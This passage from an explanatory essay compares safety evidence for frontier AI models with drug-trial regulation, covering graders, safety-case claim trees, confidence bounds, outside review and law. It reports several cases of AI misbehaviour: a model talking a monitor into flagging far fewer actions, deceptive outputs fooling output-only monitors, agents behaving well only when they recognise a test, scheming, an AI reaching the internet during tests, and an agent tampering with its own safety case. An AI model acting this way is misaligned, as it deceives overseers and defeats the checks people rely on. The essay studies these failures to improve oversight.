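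| Anthropic's monitor for Mythos 5 | The monitor accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real | About 1% of actions flagged, against about 50% without the explanations | Grade the same record with and without them |

Only the comparison in the first row requires running the model again. For the other two, a reviewer with complete transcripts and enough time could find the fault. If a fault affects 5% of runs and is visible in the transcript, a reviewer who reads 59 randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

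Recoding the grader won't help if every grader of its kind has the same weakness. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Panfilov and colleagues in which models' deliberately misleading answers to harmful requests fooled every monitor tested that looked only at the model's output. It also cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that the attack success rates compared in published work often measure different things. A reviewer who has only the scores can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the scoring rules.

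### What outside evaluators get to see

Some AI developers give outsiders information that they don't make public. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic promises in its April 2026 policy to publish risk reports with few redactions and to give external reviewers private versions. OpenAI names government bodies in the United States and Britain among its external evaluators. These arrangements differ between companies, and none is a standard that developers must meet.

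When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed more than most developers do. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes, AISI and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, published their own evaluations. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that important sections of the risk report remained redacted, and that outsiders still could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

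Less information is public for the industry as a whole. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100. No major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers couldn't rule out that models had been trained on the answers.

A reviewer's access also limits which checks are possible. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can rerun the tests with fresh prompts, but can't inspect the grader or see how the developer combined the results. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit. FDA reviewers are in a much stronger position because they can ask for the code before the trial begins and reject evidence they can't check.

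### A proposed standard for safety claims

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require evidence that others can check for any paper claiming that an advanced model is safe enough. The authors of such a paper would list each safety claim and the material needed to evaluate it. They would also describe which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with what other software, and how uncertain the result is. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

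| Tier | Who sees the material | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that the model is safe to release |

Publishing a test of whether an AI model can help build biological weapons could itself help someone build such a weapon. The controlled tier is a reasonable answer to this risk, and drug regulators already allow something similar. A sponsor may leave the exact rule for enlarging a trial out of the main protocol, because anyone who knew the rule and the new number of patients could work out how well the drug was doing, but FDA still receives the rule. The restricted tier is more controversial. Tests for some of the most dangerous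 capabilities are also the hardest to share, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a test that nobody outside the company can check.

A reviewer given confidential material could leak it, or go easy on a company that might later offer them a job. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit the panel to government AI institutes and academics with no ties to the companies. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, the hosts would log all access to the material, and anyone who had worked with the material's authors in the past five years would step aside. These rules are sensible, but qualified reviewers are already scarce, and the five-year rule would exclude many of them.

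Reviewer capacity is probably the harder problem. The confidential panel would have five to seven members and take at most five papers per conference cycle in its pilot year, while twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 alone. In the first year, before the pilot, ordinary reviewers would check only that the list of claims was present and made sense. That check would catch missing information, but not a grader that counts UNSAFE as SAFE. An invented example in the proposal describes training that "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. A reader can spot that error because both figures are given, but most faults in code are not visible in the paper.

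Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to accept the standard to get a respected conference's approval. That may work for research papers, but it is less likely to affect the documents developers publish on the day they release a model, because those don't need a conference's approval.

A partial audit would be much cheaper than repeating the full evaluation. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 3,000 agent runs, but the true failure rate is 1%. About 300 fresh runs would give an auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At $5 a run, that would cost $1,500, plus the time of someone who can read the transcripts. The auditor would have to choose the runs after the developer had frozen the model and harness, and would need access to the model version the developer tested.

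## Writing simulated evidence into a safety case and keeping it current

Suppose a bank wants to release a customer service agent and counts it as unsafe if it fails in at least 1% of uses. The bank adopts the middle rule of the two-look gate, which has a false clearance rate of 4.4% if the tests are independent and the grader is perfect. Before the bank can claim a false clearance rate below 5% in its safety case, it has to show that the gate it ran resembles the one in the calculation.

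### A claim tree for the gate

Safety engineers often draw an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the conditions it depends on below, and the evidence at the bottom. They use the term "defeater" for a finding that would undermine a claim. The bank's main claim is that its gate has less than a 5% chance of clearing an agent that fails in 1% or more of its intended uses. The 4.4% supports this claim if four conditions hold.

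| Condition | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the intended use | A comparison of the test requests with the bank's logs | Customers make a kind of request that the tests left out |
| The simulator is credible | People repeat some of the simulated conversations and check the grader's verdicts | The agent fails more often with people, or the grader misses failures |
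| The code is right and the gate ran as calculated | Planted failures, a second program written independently, and a log of every attempt | A script that always fails gets a pass, or the log shows an earlier failed attempt |
| The agent behaves the same under test | Runs with signs of a test or of real use, assigned at random | The failure rate drops when the agent sees signs of a test |

A defeater shows that the 4.4% may no longer describe the gate, but it doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. Some defeaters are easy to repair. For example, if the grader misses one failure in five, the bank can tighten the rule and recalculate. But if the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, the bank can't usefully recalculate until it knows how often that happens.

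The bank should also check whether one fault could break several conditions at once. If the same AI model plays the customers, grades the answers and writes the second program, a single blind spot could affect three of the four rows.

Even if all four conditions hold, the tree supports a claim about the gate, not about the agent. As with drugs, the share of unsafe agents among those that pass depends on how many unsafe agents reach the gate, as well as on the gate itself.

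### How doubt about the conditions limits the conclusion

Let $\alpha$ be the simulated false clearance rate and $d$ the probability that at least one condition fails. In the worst case, a failed condition means that the gate clears every unsafe agent. The overall rate is then at most

$$(1-d)\,\alpha + d.$$

If $\alpha$ is 5% and $d$ is 10%, this comes to 4.5% plus 10%, or 14.5%.

| Chance that a condition fails | Bound with a simulated rate of 5% | Bound with a simulated rate of 0.1% |
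|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

At 10% doubt, making the gate fifty times as strict lowers the bound only from 14.5% to 10.1%. Halving the doubt to 5% without changing the gate lowers it to 9.8%, so the bank should probably fund checks of the simulated customers against real ones before it funds a stricter gate.

The worst case is often too pessimistic, and the bank can use simulation to find out by how much. A grader that misses one failure in five raises false clearance from 4.4% to about 11%. If there is a 10% chance that the grader has this flaw, and nothing else could go wrong, the overall rate is 5.1%. In the earlier password-reset example, the wrong mix of requests raised false clearance to 54%, which gives an overall rate of 9.4% under the same assumptions. The worst case is realistic for test recognition, because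 an agent that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them will always pass.

The 10% is a judgement, because nobody has a record of 100 similar gates showing how many had a failed condition. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about it by a factor of three.

Doubt of this kind can be much larger than a very small risk limit. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million per year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the yearly probability of a catastrophe if it is wrong has to be below one in 100,000, and the developer needs separate evidence for that figure. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and challenging safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest combining a firm judgement about 99% of the confidence with a conservative judgement about the remaining 1%.

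*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three smaller claims: the developer would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut down the model within one more day. Barrett and colleagues assigned these claims illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for doubts about the reasoning that connects them.

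They combined the figures in two ways. The product method, which multiplies the confidences as if the claims were independent, gave 20%. The sum-of-doubts method, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, gave zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence. By the same arithmetic, the bank would need 99% confidence in each of its four conditions and in the claim that the four are enough.

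Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on the chance that all the claims are true even without it. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false. The sum of doubts is therefore the safer choice for the bank, whose conditions could easily fail together.

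Both methods give more thorough cases lower scores, because each hidden assumption an engineer notices and writes down counts as another doubt. Assurance 2.0 allows manual corrections for this, but they bring back the subjectivity that the numbers were supposed to reduce. Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate a panel of experts estimating the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but several copies of a model could make the same mistake.

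Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with absolute figures and would use them mainly for less critical systems, which seems right. The calculation is most useful for finding the condition that most weakens the conclusion, and 14.5% is better read as "well above 5%" than as a measurement.

### What happened when engineers tried to write real cases

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share. DeepMind reasoned that scheming on that scale requires both exceptional stealth and situational awareness, and that the model did poorly on tests of these abilities.

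Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise its clear structure and open tests, but they found that the evidence gave weaker support to claims higher in the argument tree. The test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the case needs, which is that the model lacked the stealth that matters in deployment.

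The reviewers also challenged the premise that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes without any stealth, and a model with access to the right system might not need it either. The published case did not define severe harm or state a level of confidence. It also did not justify how long its conclusion would stay valid, even though the conclusion relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve. Some of these gaps may be unfair to hold against the case, because it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on release or had written it as research.

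*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' code. The top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Harm is unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or injures more than one person.

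The draft assigns half of this probability to harm from human malice and half to everything else. It splits the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the company's own computers. The draft assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to the code and none to the computers, but acknowledges that this last split isn't settled.

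The case needs several defences because showing a failure rate this low for a single defence takes far more tests. Suppose the agent makes one attempt to slip harmful code into a robot. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1 in 40,000 harmful changes, RobotCorp would need to plant about 120,000 and have reviewers catch them all. If reviewers miss 1 in 200 and physical limits on the robot fail to stop 1 in 200 of those, the combined rate is also 1 in 40,000, and about 600 tests of each defence with no failures would be enough. This works only if the defences fail independently, which the company would also need evidence for.

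RobotCorp has gathered none of the evidence for its new controls, and the draft supports continuing to fund the work rather than deploying. The researchers list as an open problem that they have no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure. They also could not build on Google DeepMind's safety case, because it assumed oversight inside Google that a customer doesn't get with the model. In other industries, suppliers of safety-critical parts state the conditions under which their claims hold, and AI developers could do the same for the companies that use their models.

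### Criticism of AI safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The worry is understandable, because a team that has to argue for safety will look for supporting arguments. Engineers have long complained of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision already made.

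Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that evaluation in safety engineering continues until the system is retired. They add that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both replies are correct about good practice in other industries, but they are less reassuring about AI companies, because the same researchers find that most AI safety cases so far focus on release.

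British safety law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If developers applied this principle to simulated rates, a gate with 4.4% false clearance wouldn't be good enough merely because the limit is 5%. The strictest of the earlier gates brings the rate down to 3.2%. For a very safe agent, it needs about 153 more tests on average. At $5 each, these cost about $770, which a bank would struggle to argue is grossly disproportionate.

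Many AI systems have no agreed standard of acceptable risk, so Lee and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This approach is practical, but often nobody certified the old arrangement as safe. They also propose software that builds and checks safety cases, stores approved versions, and adds new test results automatically.

Automatic updates would help keep the evidence current, but the RobotCorp researchers warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody understands them, and that an agent inside a company could tamper with its own safety case. They want the person who signs the case to show that they can explain it, challenge it and predict what would invalidate it. The researchers designed tests for this but haven't tried them on a real decision-maker.

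### What developers report

Published safety documents contain many numbers, but few connect them to the final judgement. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 comes closest to drug-trial practice, but it did not include a limit that, if exceeded, would have stopped the release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents a structured argument with numbered claims and a list of limitations. It grades the claims in words, for example rating unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support that claim, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are, which a reader can't work out from the grades. An online post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, rebuilt the report's argument as products of probabilities and found that one of the factors had no stated level.

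A verbal risk rating can still show that an assessment has changed. Anthropic used to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". In a later system card (the document that accompanies a new model), it rated the risk "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The incidents were a defeater for the earlier rating. But without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

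Anthropic uses a numerical marker for AI research, a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that internal measures show no such doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. The two measures may not match exactly. If they do, the estimate is just under the threshold but could be well over it, like a simulated error rate of 2.4% with an interval that extends well past the 2.5% limit. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision to treat the threshold as not crossed.

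Biological risk has the opposite problem, in that there are measurements but no stated limit. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the next threshold, but wants to know what result would have shown that it had, a question that drug sponsors have to answer about their own trials in advance.

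The scope of a test can also be unclear. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its attempts to defeat the monitoring system had covered only one key component, not the whole system. In the bank's tree, such a test would be evidence for only part of a condition.

Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers across the industry often publish a summary of expert red-teaming, but almost never the procedure or the reason for the threshold. No major developer seems to have published a false clearance rate for its whole release procedure, or a grid of scenarios with an argument that they cover the intended use.

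### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the model using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not set an error rate.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply, and it contains much of what a safety case needs. A developer that signs the safety chapter has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation. These conditions amount to a list of defeaters. The developer's evaluations should also be valid and reproducible. But the code lets developers estimate risks in numbers or in words, so they can rate a risk "low" without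 giving a number.

The developer normally sends this report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but can sometimes send the full version shortly afterwards. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, though the office can ask questions and the Act allows fines from August 2026. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

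California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a developer from hiding failed attempts at a test. It doesn't require an outside evaluation, a statistical standard, or government review of the evidence before release.

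New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. As of early December 2026, no US federal law required developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Review before release therefore depends mostly on agreements between developers and evaluators. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but described itself as uncertain.

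Outside reviews can be blunt even on these terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report but appeared two months after it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication and made no redactions. The FDA's reviewers, by contrast, can keep a drug off the market until they are satisfied.

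### When the evidence expires

RobotCorp's draft ties its claim to an exact configuration of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can no longer add code to the product and can only propose changes until it passes the tests again. This rule resembles FDA's demand for new simulations when the placebo death rate falls outside the simulated range, but it applies before the change causes trouble.

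The bank could write similar rules into its safety case.

| Change | Evidence it voids | What the bank should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All test results, including those on test recognition | The whole gate, with fresh tests |
| New tool, permission, instruction or contact with other agents | Results from the old configuration | The whole gate in the new configuration |
| New kinds of request, or a large shift in the mix | The claim that the scenarios cover the intended use | New scenarios and a new calculation |
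| New grader, or a repair to the test software | The recorded failure counts | Planted failures, then a regrade of the saved transcripts |
| More failures in use than expected | Possibly any of the four conditions | A search for the cause, then a revised simulation |

Vaid's experiments showed that one added line can matter a lot, so even a single new instruction can justify running the gate again.

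Each retest is another chance to clear an unsafe version by mistake. If the bank updated its agent every month and every version were unsafe, a gate with a 4.4% false clearance rate would have about a 42% chance of clearing at least one in a year. The bank can tighten the gate with each update, as Sun and colleagues' validator does, or update less often.

The bank has to check for failures in use on a schedule. Suppose it reviews 500 randomly chosen conversations each month and reopens the safety case if it finds three or more failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about an 88% chance of triggering this in the first month. One that fails 0.1% of the time will trigger it in 1.4% of months, but because the check is repeated monthly, the chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is about 16%. That is probably acceptable, because a false alarm takes some staff time, while a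 missed failure may cost customers money.

Monitoring also depends on conditions that can fail, such as searching all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence, but it could still have missed incidents that the scan didn't flag or that Claude's review didn't catch.

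A safeguard can also be missing from the start. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded an earlier risk verdict as a result. A simple daily check that each safeguard in the safety case is running would have revealed the missing filters, which simulations with the filters on could not have done.

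Scheduled reports can lag behind events. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, the company's policy also requires it to discuss how a significantly more capable model affects the previous report. This trigger is sensible but omits changes in use, which can invalidate the evidence even if the model hasn't changed.

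### Whether AI needs drug-style approval

Some researchers want a regulator to decide whether the most capable models can go on sale, as the FDA does for drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for this in *Safe before sale* (2023). Developers would carry the burden of proof, and a regulator would examine the evidence directly.

The strongest argument for an approval body concerns incentives. The body, rather than the developer, could set the scenarios and the threshold in advance. It could also demand the code and count every attempt. Companies would have a reason to pay for better evidence, since they could not sell without approval.

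Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are doubtful that a simple copy of drug regulation would work. They identify four areas of poor fit:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance, whereas a model changes with updates, tools and instructions.
- Nobody can list the possible harms or put reliable probabilities on them, so it is unclear what the required experiments should measure.
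- The risks can spread. A patient bears most of the risk of a drug, but one person's use of a model can harm people who never agreed to it.
- Many parties share the work. One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third puts it in front of customers.

They remain open to approval in the future because they expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests, which could remove some of these obstacles.

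The first obstacle looks the most manageable. The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices seek advance authorisation for a plan of specified changes, much as researchers set the rules for changing an adaptive trial before it begins. An AI regulator could likewise approve a configuration together with the tests that each update must pass. The difficulty of listing harms is more serious, because the public would take an approval based on a simulated error rate to mean that a model is safe, when the rate covers only the failures somebody thought to simulate.

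Risks that spread make it harder to base approval on evidence from a few users, but they also make it more dangerous to release a model first and correct it later, particularly if anyone can download it. Requiring approval would also delay useful systems, favour companies that can afford the paperwork, and depend on reviewers who are already scarce.

Approval seems easiest to defend for narrow uses with serious consequences, such as an agent that can move customers' money. The regulator could define the configuration, list most of the requests and check the failure rate afterwards. For general-purpose models, the regulator could reasonably start with only the right to see the code and transcripts before release, add scenarios after the developer has frozen the model, and publish the findings without the developer's consent. In doing so, it would also find out whether the evidence is good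 enough to base an approval on.
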